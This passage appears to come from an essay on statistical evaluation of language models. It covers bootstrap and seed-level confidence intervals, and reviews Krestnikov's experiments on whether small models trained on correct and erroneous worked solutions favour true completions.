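The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, gives a range of plausible values for the average difference, which a p-value does not. The researcher draws pairs at random from the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new set is as large as the original. Some pairs appear more than once and others not at all. The average difference in the new set is one bootstrap estimate. The researcher repeats this several thousand times (Krestnikov used 5,000 repetitions in the November version), and the middle 95% of the estimates give a 95% confidence interval.

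The six differences above average +0.027. One resample might contain +0.06 twice, −0.02 twice, +0.01 and −0.03, which average +0.01. Over all possible resamples, the middle 95% of the averages run from about −0.01 to +0.06. This range includes zero, so six pairs are too few to establish the direction of the effect, which agrees with the Wilcoxon result. The bootstrap doesn't require symmetry, and it works for the median or pair accuracy as well as for the mean.

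The bootstrap needs a reasonable number of pairs. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formula for error bars, which rests on the central limit theorem, suits benchmarks with thousands of questions but usually makes the error bars far too narrow on small ones. For example, if a model gets 25 of 25 pairs right, both the formula and the bootstrap give an interval from 100% to 100%, whereas an exact binomial calculation gives 86% to 100%. When Krestnikov restricted one test on Wikipedia paragraphs to completions of equal length, only 25 problems were left in each condition.

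### What five thousand pairs can and cannot show

Large test sets have the opposite problem, because even a tiny departure from 50% becomes significant. On the 4,951 pairs of the March version, a model with no tendency either way would typically score about 0.7 percentage points away from 50% by chance. A pair accuracy of 51.2% is already significant at the 5% level in a one-sided sign test, and at 52% the p-value is about 0.002. At 81.5%, the p-value has more than 400 zeros after the decimal point. Krestnikov concedes in the March version that p-values become tiny with so many pairs.

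The p-value depends on both the size of an effect and the amount of data, so it cannot show whether the effect is large enough to matter. Pair accuracy and the mean difference are effect sizes, and adding pairs makes their estimates more precise without systematically raising or lowering them. A paper that reports only p < 10⁻⁶ for thousands of pairs has ruled out a difference of exactly zero, which few people would have expected.

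These p-values also assume independent pairs, and pairs made from shared templates are not independent. If a model has learned to factor quadratics, it will probably do well on most pairs about factoring quadratics, so the hundredth such pair adds little to the first ninety-nine. For groups of $m$ pairs each, where $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same group, the standard error is

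$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{grouped}} = \mathrm{SE}_{\text{independent}} \times \sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

Suppose that 5,000 pairs come from 50 templates with 100 pairs each, and that the correlation within a template is only 0.05. The standard error is then 2.4 times as large as the formula for independent pairs gives, and the 5,000 pairs provide as much information as about 840 independent ones.

Miller measured the effect on existing benchmarks with clustered standard errors, which use the correlation observed within groups of questions. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. On MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it hardly changed. The ordinary bootstrap doesn't account for the grouping, because it too treats every question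 as an independent draw.

The remedy is to resample whole groups, as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question are not independent. The same would apply to pairs that repeat one fact in different wordings. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a related approach, a mixed-effects model, which gives each group its own random shift and estimates the size of those shifts.

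How much grouping matters depends on how broad the claim is. In Krestnikov's invented world, models trained with random errors had a pair accuracy of 57.7%, with a Wilcoxon p-value below 10⁻⁶ for every seed. But accuracy varied by type of entity, from 68.7% for minerals and 62.2% for plants to 51.4% for animals and 49.1% for potions. The small p-value is relevant to a claim about further pairs on these same four types. A claim about types of thing in general rests on only four observations, which give a 95% interval of about 43% to 73%, a range that includes chance. Grouping by the 15 rules that governed this world would be a reasonable compromise.

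### What four seeds support

Testing more pairs can't show how another training run would have turned out, so Krestnikov trained four models in each of his main conditions. The four models from the March version that ranked differently by pair accuracy than by average difference were trained on random errors at equal frequency. Their average paired differences were 0.0478, 0.0494, 0.0483 and 0.0465 nats per token, with a mean of 0.0480.

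A bootstrap over seeds works like the one over pairs, but it draws whole models. One resample might contain the first model twice, the third once and the fourth once, which gives an average of 0.0476. There are 4⁴ = 256 equally likely sequences of draws, but because order doesn't matter, there are only 35 distinct resamples. The middle 95% of the averages run from 0.0470 to 0.0490. Since every resample draws from the same four numbers, no average can fall below 0.0465 or rise above 0.0494.

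That makes the interval too narrow. The standard alternative for small samples is Student's t, which widens the interval because a few values give a poor estimate of the spread. With thousands of observations, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the mean. With four seeds the multiplier is 3.18, and with three it is 4.30. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) uses 4.30 for its three training runs. For Krestnikov's four differences, the t interval runs from 0.0461 to 0.0499, almost twice as wide as the bootstrap interval.

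The seed bootstrap has a worse fault as a test of whether an effect exists. If all four values have the same sign, every resample's average has that sign too, so the interval excludes zero however small or scattered the values are. If training had no tendency in either direction, all four values would still share a sign in 12.5% of experiments, so a 95% seed bootstrap interval would exclude zero at least that often, when it should do so in only 5%.

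A binomial test on the signs of the four averages gives the same number. If all four have the same sign, the two-sided p-value is 2/16, or 0.125, the smallest possible with four seeds. It takes six seeds that all agree to get below 0.05.

In this case, the binomial test's p-value of 0.125 understates the evidence because the test doesn't use the sizes of the seed averages, just as the sign test doesn't use the sizes of the differences within pairs. The mean is 40 times the standard deviation between seeds, and a t-test, which assumes that seed averages follow a normal distribution, gives a p-value of about 4 in a million. We shouldn't expect a fifth seed to come out negative. When seeds vary more, the evidence may be weaker. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers* (2026), which also uses four seeds, compares designs with t-tests on the differences between models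 with the same seed and reports whether each difference keeps its sign in every run.

Many papers use "±" for something other than an interval of this kind. In Krestnikov's November version, it gives the standard deviation across seeds, computed as if those seeds were the whole population. His 59.0% ± 0.8% for the four models at the start of this section becomes 57.5% to 60.5% as a t interval, which is still well above 50%. The t interval is much wider with only two seeds, because two runs can show that results vary but give almost no idea of how much. One of his control conditions has a share of 64.1% ± 4.4%, from seeds at 59.7% and 68.5%, and its t interval would extend 56 points to either side.

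How much results vary between seeds also depends on what the model is learning. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on minimal pairs for grammar and found that they agreed closely in most conditions, with a median gap of 0.02 between the best and worst seed on a score derived from accuracy. But for one construction, on which the models averaged only 75.2%, the mean gap was 0.18. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) studied fine-tuning and found that the variation from retraining with a new seed was about twice the sampling error that papers usually report.

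New seeds typically change a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data, but not the contents of the corpus. In the March version, Krestnikov tested coherent errors at equal frequency in two experiments with separately generated corpora. The four-seed interval was entirely above zero in one experiment and entirely below it in the other. Either result alone would have looked conclusive, but their disagreement suggests that the corpus, or something else that differed between the experiments, mattered more than the seed.

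### Sixteen out of sixteen

Pooling conditions is one way around the limit of four seeds. In the March version, Krestnikov combined four conditions with four seeds each. All 16 models favoured the correct completions, so a two-sided binomial test gives a p-value of 2/2¹⁶, or 3.05 × 10⁻⁵. For each condition separately, the p-value remains 0.125.

The pooled calculation treats the 16 results as independent coin tosses. But Krestnikov used the same four seeds, 42 to 45, in every condition, along with the same kind of model and related training data. If a seed produces starting parameters that happen to suit the correct solutions, it may do so in all four conditions. In the extreme case, the four conditions would always agree for a given seed, leaving only four independent results and a p-value of 0.125 again. The true p-value lies somewhere between 0.125 and the pooled value, but we can't tell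 where from the count of 16 alone.

Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, treated a similar result more cautiously. Sweeney studied how the order of training data affects a model and found a positive median effect for all 12 combinations of data sources. A binomial test would give p = 0.0005, but because the combinations shared sources, Sweeney presented the agreement as descriptive rather than as a significance test.

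Even if all the runs were independent, a significant result in the pooled test would be evidence only that at least one of the four conditions has an effect. Much of that evidence could come from one strong condition, so a claim about each condition needs enough seeds in each. Runs can also agree because of a flaw they all share. If the incorrect completions in a test set were consistently longer, all 16 models could favour the correct ones just because they are shorter.

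### Resampling seeds and pairs together

The results of a multi-seed experiment form a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each pair. A bootstrap over pairs resamples the columns, and a bootstrap over seeds resamples the rows. Sellam and colleagues proposed the Multi-Bootstrap, which does both. It draws models and test examples separately, each with replacement, then scores every drawn model on the same drawn examples and averages the results. Repeating this about a thousand times gives an interval that reflects the uncertainty from both seeds and pairs.

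Doing both matters because neither kind of data can make up for a shortage of the other. For $S$ seeds and $N$ independent pairs, the variance of the overall average is roughly

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{\Delta}) \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{pair}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{SN}.$$

The first term reflects how much the models differ on average, the second how much the pairs differ, and the third how much particular models differ on particular pairs. Adding pairs shrinks the last two terms but not the first. An analysis that omits the first term therefore gets worse as the test set grows, because its interval narrows around a value that may be wrong. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, showed the same problem when one model grades another's answers. Intervals that ignored the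 choice of grader and prompt contained the right value less often as the number of answers grew.

In an example from Sellam and colleagues, the conclusion depends on what is resampled. They compared 25 BERT models (BERT is an early language model from Google) whose final stage of training used text with the gendered pronouns swapped with 25 that used such text from the start. They measured how closely each model's handling of pronouns followed the actual gender balance of 60 occupations. The correlation was 0.064 lower in the second group. Resampling only the seeds gave p = 0.005, which would have suggested a clear improvement, but resampling only the occupations gave p = 0.053, and resampling both gave p = 0.132.

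When the models in one group are further-trained versions of those in the other, the Multi-Bootstrap samples each original model together with its further-trained version. This removes the variation that both inherit from their shared starting point. Sellam and colleagues compared the original BERT models with further-trained versions in this way and found that the correlation was 0.162 lower in the further-trained models (p = 0.001).

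Many papers still resample only test items or only training seeds. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) trained ten models per method and tested them on grammatical minimal pairs, among other tasks. It averaged over the ten seeds and resampled only the test items, so its intervals describe how those ten models would perform on new items. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) reports both item-level and seed-level analyses for fine-tuned models. On chrF++, a measure of overlap between a model's text and a reference, item-level comparisons clearly separated one small model from two others, but the wider seed-level intervals did not separate any of the three.

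However, the Multi-Bootstrap does not solve the problem of having few seeds. Its mathematical justification requires many seeds as well as many examples, and with four models it draws from the same 35 combinations as before. For experiments like Krestnikov's, a more cautious report would give a t interval over the seed averages, alongside a bootstrap over groups of pairs for each model. Where training takes little compute, as with his smallest models, ten or twenty runs would be better still.

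### Which null hypothesis the test rejects

Each of these tests has a null hypothesis, which describes what the results would look like if there were no effect. Under the sign test's null, each pair is a fair coin toss, and under the Wilcoxon test's null, the differences are symmetric around zero. An interval that excludes zero rejects the hypothesis that the average difference is zero. Rejecting any of these hypotheses is evidence of a preference for truth only if a model without that preference would match the null. The pairs cannot confirm that it would, because a model can also score far above 50% by reproducing the frequencies in its training data if the errors take many forms.

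In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how wrong an assumed null can be by testing a model that had not changed. They gave Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, two rounds of 128 attempts at each of a set of competition mathematics problems, with no training in between. A common rule for detecting new abilities counts a problem as gained if the model never solved it in the first round but solved it at least once in the second. By this rule, the model gained 7 of the 25 problems it had previously failed. The average rate over 110 such comparisons was 17.6%, rather than the zero one would naturally assume. Xu and colleagues conclude that researchers need to measure the null separately for each statistic.

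The null for the paired score should be the accuracy that a model with no preference for correct answers would get on the same pairs after training on the same text. This has to be calculated or measured. If it is 80%, a pair accuracy of 81.5% is a small effect, and a p-value computed against 50% is irrelevant. Adding pairs and seeds would only strengthen the rejection of 50%. The tests in this section can reject a null, but they can't show whether it was the right one to test.

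## Models trained from scratch on known errors

Researchers need to know what a model was trained on to work out what it would score if it had no preference for correct answers. They rarely know this for existing models, because it is hard to count how many pages in a web-sized training corpus call Sydney the capital of Australia, or to tell whether those pages are also worse written than the ones that name Canberra. A researcher who generates the training text and trains a small model only on that text knows every sentence in it and how often each one appears.

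The researcher can also remove other differences between true and false text. Krestnikov points to earlier work in which models given conflicting information favored claims that were stated more often or in more formal, polished text. In his mathematical corpora, correct and incorrect solutions have the same format, and he sets their proportions. This control makes the experiments less realistic, because a small model trained only on worked mathematics may behave differently from one trained on web text.

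### The corpora and the models

A program writes problems of four types (multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation), each with a step-by-step solution in English. It then makes incorrect versions. For a random error, it puts a plausible wrong result into a randomly chosen step. For a coherent error, it applies the false rule for that type of problem. The table shows how this works, using two invented arithmetic problems and an invented false rule. The rule adds one to the second number in every multiplication, so 6 × 7 is calculated as 6 × 8.

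| Solution | Compute 6 × 7 + 5 | Compute 9 × 4 + 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6 × 7 = 42, 42 + 5 = 47 | 9 × 4 = 36, 36 + 2 = 38 |
| Random error | 6 × 7 = 45, 45 + 5 = 50 | 9 × 4 = 36, 36 + 2 = 31 |
| Another random error | 6 × 7 = 42, 42 + 5 = 49 | 9 × 4 = 39, 39 + 2 = 41 |
| Coherent error | 6 × 7 = 48, 48 + 5 = 53 | 9 × 4 = 45, 45 + 2 = 47 |

Someone who has worked out the false rule from the first problem can predict the 45 in the second, but nothing in either problem would let them predict the 31 or the 39.

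Krestnikov built two kinds of corpus from such solutions. In the standard corpus, each problem appears once, with either a correct or an incorrect solution. In the contradictory corpus, which he calls the denoising setup, each of 5,000 problems appears with its correct solution and again with an incorrect one. Some versions of this corpus contain two or four different random errors for every correct solution.

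The models are transformers similar in design to GPT-2, in four sizes ranging from 3.5 million parameters in 4 layers to 86 million in 12. Training runs for 5,000 steps, each using 32 passages of 256 characters. That is about 41 million characters, enough to cover the contradictory corpus many times. Results level off by step 3,000 or 4,000. In one run of the largest model, pair accuracy was 90.4% at step 3,000, 86.4% at step 4,000 and 87.8% at the end, so stopping too early probably doesn't explain the findings.

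The original test used newly generated problems, each paired with one correct and one incorrect solution. The models had not been trained on these problems, so they could not recall the answers.

### High scores against random errors only

The table shows the pair accuracies from the original runs, in which half of the training solutions were correct. Each figure is an average over four seeds, except those for the largest models on the contradictory corpus, which are averages over two.

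| Parameters | Standard, random errors | Standard, coherent errors | Contradictory, random errors | Contradictory, coherent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 79.5% | 47.2% | 65.3% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 86.2% | 49.6% | 74.6% | 44.5% |
| 26 million | 87.1% | 52.6% | 81.1% | 45.8% |
| 86 million | 88.3% | 51.4% | 85.2% | 51.0% |

The models scored far above 50% against random errors, with larger models doing better, but stayed near 50% against coherent errors at every size. In the first three versions of the paper, from March and April 2026, Krestnikov took this contrast to mean that models favour correct solutions only when the mistakes have no pattern.

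The figures for random errors don't establish such a preference, because these errors can take many forms. When he remeasured the contradictory corpus in November with the family share, only the largest models still showed a preference, and it was much smaller. The figures for coherent errors don't have this flaw, because each problem has only one false completion. But they don't show that every consistent false rule can compete with the correct one. In a later experiment, models of every size favored the correct answer over the one produced by a single rule that altered only the first multiplication in each solution.

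To control for the number of wrong steps, Krestnikov made random errors that affected as many steps as the false rule. The smallest models still scored 74.5% against these errors, compared with 47.2% against coherent ones. The number of wrong steps therefore cannot explain the contrast, though the number of forms an error can take still might.

The same uncertainty affects the experiments with extra errors. With two random errors for every correct solution, the largest models' pair accuracy dropped from 85.2% to 75.2%, and with four it dropped to 65.8%. Because the four errors are all different, each one appears exactly as often as the correct solution. The March version presented the result as evidence that models can extract the truth even when errors outnumber it four to one, but that ratio counts all four errors together.

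Models trained on two wrong solutions to each problem and no correct ones still gave the correct completion the lower loss in 53.8% to 59.9% of pairs, depending on model size. The average paired difference was negative, between −0.046 and −0.111 nats per token, because the correct completion's loss was slightly lower in most pairs but much higher in the rest. Krestnikov suggests that correct solutions may be more regular, with simpler numbers and consistent signs, or that format or length may be responsible. The models may also have learned correct arithmetic from the wrong solutions, since a solution with one wrong step still contains several right ones. Whatever the cause, pair accuracy exceeded 50% without a single correct solution in training, so 50% is not a safe null for random errors.

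### The compression hypothesis

The early versions explained the contrast between random and coherent errors by compression. Predicting text and compressing it are closely related, since a program can use a model that gives a text probability $p$ to store that text in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. Training lowers the loss, so it also shortens the stored text. The minimum description length principle turns this into a rule for choosing between explanations. The best model $M$ of some data $D$ is the one that minimises

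$$L(M) + L(D \mid M),$$

where $L(M)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model and $L(D \mid M)$ is the number needed to store the data with its help.

A few rules of mathematics cover all the correct solutions, but random errors must each be stored separately. Suppose, for illustration, that each random error takes 10 bits to store. Then 5,000 of them take 50,000 bits, while a coherent false rule might take 100 bits once and generate all the errors of its type. Krestnikov reasoned that training would therefore favour correct solutions over random errors, but would not favour a true rule over a false one of similar length. As he put it in March, "the compression objective tracks consistency rather than truth". He called this the Compression–Consistency Principle and presented it as a hypothesis.

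If it held for large models, a coordinated campaign that always repeated the same false story would be harder for a model to discount than the same number of unrelated mistakes. He said in March that his experiments did not test this.

As supporting evidence, he compressed the correct and incorrect completions of nine conditions with the file compression program gzip. Pair accuracy tended to be higher when the correct completions had a larger compression advantage, with a rank correlation of 0.68 (p = 0.042). One condition, random errors in the invented world, already did not fit this pattern. It had by far the largest compression gap, about twelve times that of random errors in the standard mathematical corpus, but its pair accuracy was only 57.7%, compared with 79.5%. In the November version, Krestnikov concluded that the correlation depended on four conditions with several false rules,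 where the number of possible errors inflates pair accuracy. Two experiments designed to isolate the effect of compression failed to do so, and he now describes compression as the motivation for the study rather than a mechanism it measured.

The reasoning also doesn't explain why errors as a whole should have a probability below one half when half of the solutions in a corpus are wrong. A good compressor should assign errors a total probability of one half, however hard it is to predict which error will occur. Random errors take many bits to store, but this explains only why any particular error has a low probability.

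### Figures that changed between versions

Some of the numbers changed as well as their interpretation. The pair accuracy of the smallest models against random errors in the standard corpus fell from 83.1% to 79.5%, although one passage in the March text still compares 83% with 47%. When only 10% of the solutions were correct, the figure was 67% in March and 59.9% in November, after a re-evaluation. With 20% correct, it fell from 69% to 63.8%. The March table listed four seeds for the 69%, but in November Krestnikov reports that he has an evaluation file for only one of them and never ran two of the others. He no longer prints the random-error figures for 30% and 40% correct because their evaluation files were not kept.

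The size of one model is also unclear. The third version lists about 1 billion parameters for a model trained with FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. The fourth version lists what appears to be the same model at 490 million, with no explanation for the difference.

The results for the contradictory corpus are better supported. Krestnikov regenerated the corpora, confirmed that they matched the originals byte for byte, and retrained all four model sizes with four seeds each. Pair accuracy against random errors ranged from 71.7% to 89.2% in the new runs. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the table above because he measured them on problems from the training text, where he knows exactly how often each solution appeared.

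### When the false rule is more common

Krestnikov varied the proportion of correct solutions in the standard corpus while keeping a single false rule for each problem type. The smallest models increasingly favoured whichever solution was more common. The last column of the table gives the paired loss difference, summed over the completion, that a model would have if it reproduced the proportions exactly.

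| Correct : incorrect solutions | Pair accuracy | Pairs favouring the false rule | Difference from frequency alone (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 47.2% | 52.8% | 0 |
| 40 : 60 | 27.8% | 72.2% | −0.41 |
| 30 : 70 | 14.7% | 85.3% | −0.85 |
| 20 : 80 | 9.6% | 90.4% | −1.39 |

These percentages show the direction of the effect better than its strength. A model that exactly matched a 40 : 60 corpus would make the false completion 1.5 times as probable in every pair, so its pair accuracy would be 0%. The trained models scored 27.8%, probably because that ratio is a difference of only 0.41 nats, or about 0.005 nats per character over a completion of nearly 90 characters. Other differences between the two completions can easily outweigh it. As the majority in the corpus grows, the models give the minority completion the higher probability in fewer pairs.

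If we read the score as belief, the models believed the false rule when 80% of their training solutions followed it and had no clear opinion when half did, even though the rule was equally false in both corpora. We would expect this behaviour from a program that learns to predict its training text, and the paired score measured it correctly.

Random errors seemed to behave differently. When only a tenth of the solutions were correct, pair accuracy was still 67% in the March version, and even the later figure of 59.9% is above 50%. Krestnikov concluded in the March version that compressibility overrides frequency. But the correct answer was not as rare as it seems, because no particular error was common and the wrong solutions contained correct steps. If every solution had four steps and every wrong solution had one error, more than three quarters of all steps would be right even with 90%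 of the solutions wrong.

### Replacing names throughout Wikipedia

To test whether the results carry over to ordinary text, Krestnikov took 20,000 paragraphs from English Wikipedia and used software to find names, dates and numbers. In the coherent condition, he gave each one its own substitute and used it throughout, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". He trained the models on an equal mixture of original and altered paragraphs. He then tested them on 2,000 pairs of new paragraphs, comparing the likelihood of the original and altered continuations of the same opening.

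Pair accuracy was 48.7% for the smallest models, 46.6% and 46.4% for the next two sizes, and 45.9% for the largest. The models assigned consistently altered text at least as much probability as the original, as with the false rules of mathematics.

These models learned about the world only from the mixture, which supported the altered version as often as the original. A large model trained on the web would have read about Paris in many unaltered documents, so the result doesn't show that it would accept Tokyo as the capital of France. The substitutes can also differ in length from the original names, which may push the score slightly below 50%. A later check on single names, using only completions of equal length, also gave a score close to 50%, but it had too few problems to show whether length affects the score.

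Krestnikov also replaced each name with a random one of the same kind, which gave pair accuracies of about 70%. In the March version, he took this as evidence that models favour truth in real text too. He now says these figures can't be interpreted, because there are so many possible replacements that a model reproducing frequencies would rate the correct name as more likely in nearly every pair.

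### Why pairs replaced corpus-level loss

Before comparing correct and incorrect completions in pairs, Krestnikov compared a model's average loss on a set of correct texts with its average loss on a separate set of incorrect ones. The two methods could give opposite results. When 10% of the training solutions were correct and the errors were random, the difference in average loss between the two sets was −0.0016, slightly favouring incorrect solutions, while the average paired difference was +0.017, favouring correct ones.

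A corpus-level comparison can give the wrong result if one set contains easier problems. Suppose that correct solutions have a loss of 0.10 nats per token on easy problems and 0.30 on hard ones, and that incorrect solutions always have 0.02 more, so the paired difference is +0.02. If half of the correct texts are about easy problems, their average loss is 0.20. If 70% of the incorrect texts are about easy problems, their average loss is 0.18. The corpus-level difference is then −0.02, so the model seems to favour incorrect solutions even though it favours the correct one for every problem.

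The two methods may disagree at 10% for some reason other than unequal sets. If both score the same completions for the same problems and weight them equally, they must agree, because the average of the differences equals the difference between the averages. If they disagree, either the texts differed in something besides correctness or the methods scored or weighted them differently. With separate sets, a value as small as −0.0016 could also be due to chance, because the variation between problems doesn't cancel. The paired figure is the more trustworthy measure of the model's probabilities.

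The case for pairing is clearer in three conditions with added explanations. A false theory that needs extra text to explain away its failures should be harder to compress than a true one, so training might favour the true one. Corpus-level loss appeared to favour the truth in all three conditions, but the models scored only about 49% on paired comparisons. A likely reason is that the explanations are extra text to predict, which can raise the average loss of the texts that contain them even if the model assigns the false result the same probability as the true one.

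### Solutions that include a check

Explaining an error away made no difference in pairs, but adding a calculation that exposes the error did. In this method, which Krestnikov calls chained verification, a solution is followed by a different type of calculation that uses its result. In an invented example, a false rule moves a number to the other side of an equation without changing its sign. The equation 3x + 6 = 21 then gives 3x = 27 and x = 9, and putting 9 back into the equation gives 33 instead of 21. For 2x + 4 = 10, the same rule gives x = 7, and the check gives 18 instead of 10. The correct solution always passes the check, while the false one is off by an amount that changes from problem to problem.

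In the smallest models, pair accuracy was 70.9% with the check and 44.3% without it. An earlier table mistakenly printed the values for the contradictory corpus, so the November version uses ordinary coherent errors in the standard corpus as the baseline, which gives 47.2% for models of the same size. The advantage was smaller in larger models. Those with 12 million parameters scored 64.2% against a baseline of 49.6%, and those with 86 million scored 60.5% against 51.4%, though with only two seeds.

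Krestnikov has withdrawn his March view that this decline was a reason to doubt that checks would help at larger scales. He had reasoned that a more capable model might learn to predict the mismatches as well, since they also follow a rule. In the example, the check always misses by twice the number that was moved. Wherever he measured both pair accuracy and the family share in the contradictory corpus, the gap between them narrowed as models grew, which could by itself lower pair accuracy. He did not measure the family share for chained verification, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement is a preference for correct solutions. Some of it may come from the unusual numbers in a failed check.

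Adding correct problems of other types had a less regular effect. When they made up 25% of a corpus with coherent errors, pair accuracy on derivatives rose from 35% to 56% in the smallest models, but it fell again when their share was raised to 50%. Krestnikov suggests that the larger share diluted the corpus.

When a result is checked, the text that follows depends on whether the result is correct. Correctness also affects later text when true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on such data. Telling true from false then lowers the loss on later tokens, and the model developed internal states that separated the two. The researchers also found supporting evidence in existing language models.

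That study looked mainly at internal states and did not rely on pairs of completions, but it suggests that such comparisons should also control for whether the preceding statement is true. If a model has learned that false statements tend to occur together, it may assign a higher probability to the correct completion after a true statement but to the incorrect one after a false statement.

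## When an answer can be wrong in many ways

Suppose half of the worked solutions in a training corpus give 42 as the answer to 6 × 7. The other half are wrong, with 41, 43, 45 and 48 each appearing in an eighth of all solutions, and nothing in the text helps to predict which error comes next. A frequency-matching model, which only reproduces how often each answer occurs, assigns 42 a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.125.

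A paired test compares 42 with one wrong number at a time. The model gives 42 four times the probability of each wrong number, so its pair accuracy is 100%, even though it doesn't favour correct answers beyond their frequency. The wrong numbers together have half of the probability, so half of the answers sampled from the model would be wrong.

### Why the correct answer wins every pair

Let a fraction $c$ of the solutions be correct, and let the rest fall evenly into $N$ false forms. A frequency-matching model gives the correct completion a probability of $c$ and each false one a probability of $(1-c)/N$. The correct completion wins every pair if

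$$c > \frac{1-c}{N}, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad N > \frac{1-c}{c}.$$

If errors are split evenly among false forms, the correct form is more common than any one of them with two false forms when half of the solutions are correct, and with ten when only a tenth are. Random errors in a solution with several steps can easily take ten forms, which may be why Krestnikov's models still scored 59.9% after training on a corpus in which nine out of ten solutions were wrong.

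This doesn't depend on which answer is correct. If half of the solutions gave 48 as the answer and the rest were split evenly among 41, 42, 43 and 45, the same model would assign 48 a higher likelihood than the correct 42 in every comparison.

Pair accuracy correctly measures which of two completions is more likely. In the first corpus, 42 is the most probable single answer, and a program that always output the most probable answer would always be right. But a high score doesn't show that a model is more likely to give a correct answer than a wrong one, because the test compares the correct answer with only a small share of the possible wrong answers.

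Two other measures show the difference. The realized share is the probability of the correct completion divided by the combined probability of that completion and the particular incorrect completion that the corpus contained. In the example, it is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.125), or 80%. The family share divides the same probability by the combined probability of the correct completion and all the incorrect ones, which gives 0.5/(0.5 + 4 × 0.125), or 50%. The table shows how the measures change with the number of false forms when half of the solutions are correct.

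| False forms | Probability of each | Paired loss difference (nats) | Pair accuracy | Realized share | Family share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | tie | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.125 | 1.39 | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 2.30 | 100% | 91% | 50% |

The paired loss difference is log $N$. It grows without limit as the errors become more varied, even though the model and the corpus favour the correct answer no more in the last row than in the first.

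### Correct answers with many wordings

The same arithmetic can lower the correct answer's score. If writers state a truth and a falsehood equally often, but use four wordings for the truth and only one for the falsehood, each true wording has a probability of 0.125 and the false one has 0.5. Pair accuracy is then 0% and the realized share is 20%.

This mirror case has been studied for longer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how it affects multiple-choice tests. One question asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The only sensible option is "whirlpool bath", but a language model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't among the options, and this leaves less for the rarer phrase. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 correctly gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but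 it gives "Canada" the higher probability when the correct option is written "U.S. of A."

The proposed remedy was a version of PMI, the scoring rule that discounts completions already likely without the question. With the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on the science questions of OpenBookQA and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA. But it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC Easy, another set of science questions.

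To test whether competition between wordings was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the questions in COPA, a test of cause and effect. For a question about why a bar closed, they put each of two explanations in the prompt and scored the same sentence about the bar after it, rather than scoring the explanations as completions. Because only one text is scored, different wordings of an answer cannot compete for probability. "It was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30AM" had log-probabilities of about −16 and −20 as completions, but the sentence about the bar had a log-probability of about −12 when either was the prompt.

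The average results are less clear than the example. Holtzman and colleagues concluded that competition was the main reason plain probability did worse than PMI. Yet reversing the questions improved the accuracy of plain probability in only four of their eight models, and in the largest model accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. Competition clearly changes the scores of particular wordings, but this experiment is weak evidence that it causes many wrong answers.

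*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) gives a limit on how much competition between wordings can affect the result. Ideally, a researcher would add up the probabilities of every wording of each answer, but it is usually impossible to list them all. The missing wordings can have at most the probability left over after the listed options. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 remains. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that answer would reach only 0.45, so competition cannot have changed the result. This guarantee does not hold for the earlier invented example of Australia's capital, where half of the probability lay outside the pair.

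Wiegreffe and colleagues also found that listing the options in the prompt led models to put nearly all their probability on those options, at least when they answered with a letter. If competition had been lowering accuracy, accuracy should have risen too. It did for some models, but Meta's OPT 30B and a smaller GPT-3 model called curie were most accurate with the prompts that led them to put the least probability on the options.

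*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) proposes scoring each answer by its most probable paraphrase, arguing that a sum or average over paraphrases would measure how well a model copes with different phrasings. That objection is fair for an average, but a sum also estimates how probable the answer is in any wording, which is what Wiegreffe and colleagues wanted. Choosing the best paraphrase doesn't help when the errors are different answers. The numbers 41, 43, 45 and 48 are four separate claims, and 42 still scores higher than any of them.

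### The family share and its null

In Krestnikov's mathematical corpora, a program writes every correct solution in exactly one way, so only the wrong answers can split their probability. The program also follows a known procedure when it makes errors. It is therefore possible to list the false family of a problem, meaning every incorrect completion that the program could have written for it. With $F(x)$ as the false family for the prompt $x$,

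$$\text{family share} = \frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p(y^+ \mid x) + \sum_{y \in F(x)} p(y \mid x)}.$$

The null, which is the value for a frequency-matching model, is the fraction of the corpus's solutions that are correct. If half are correct, the model gives 0.5 to the correct completion and 0.5 to the family of incorrect completions as a whole. The null is then 50% regardless of how many errors the family contains or how common each one is, because the sum in the denominator includes all of them.

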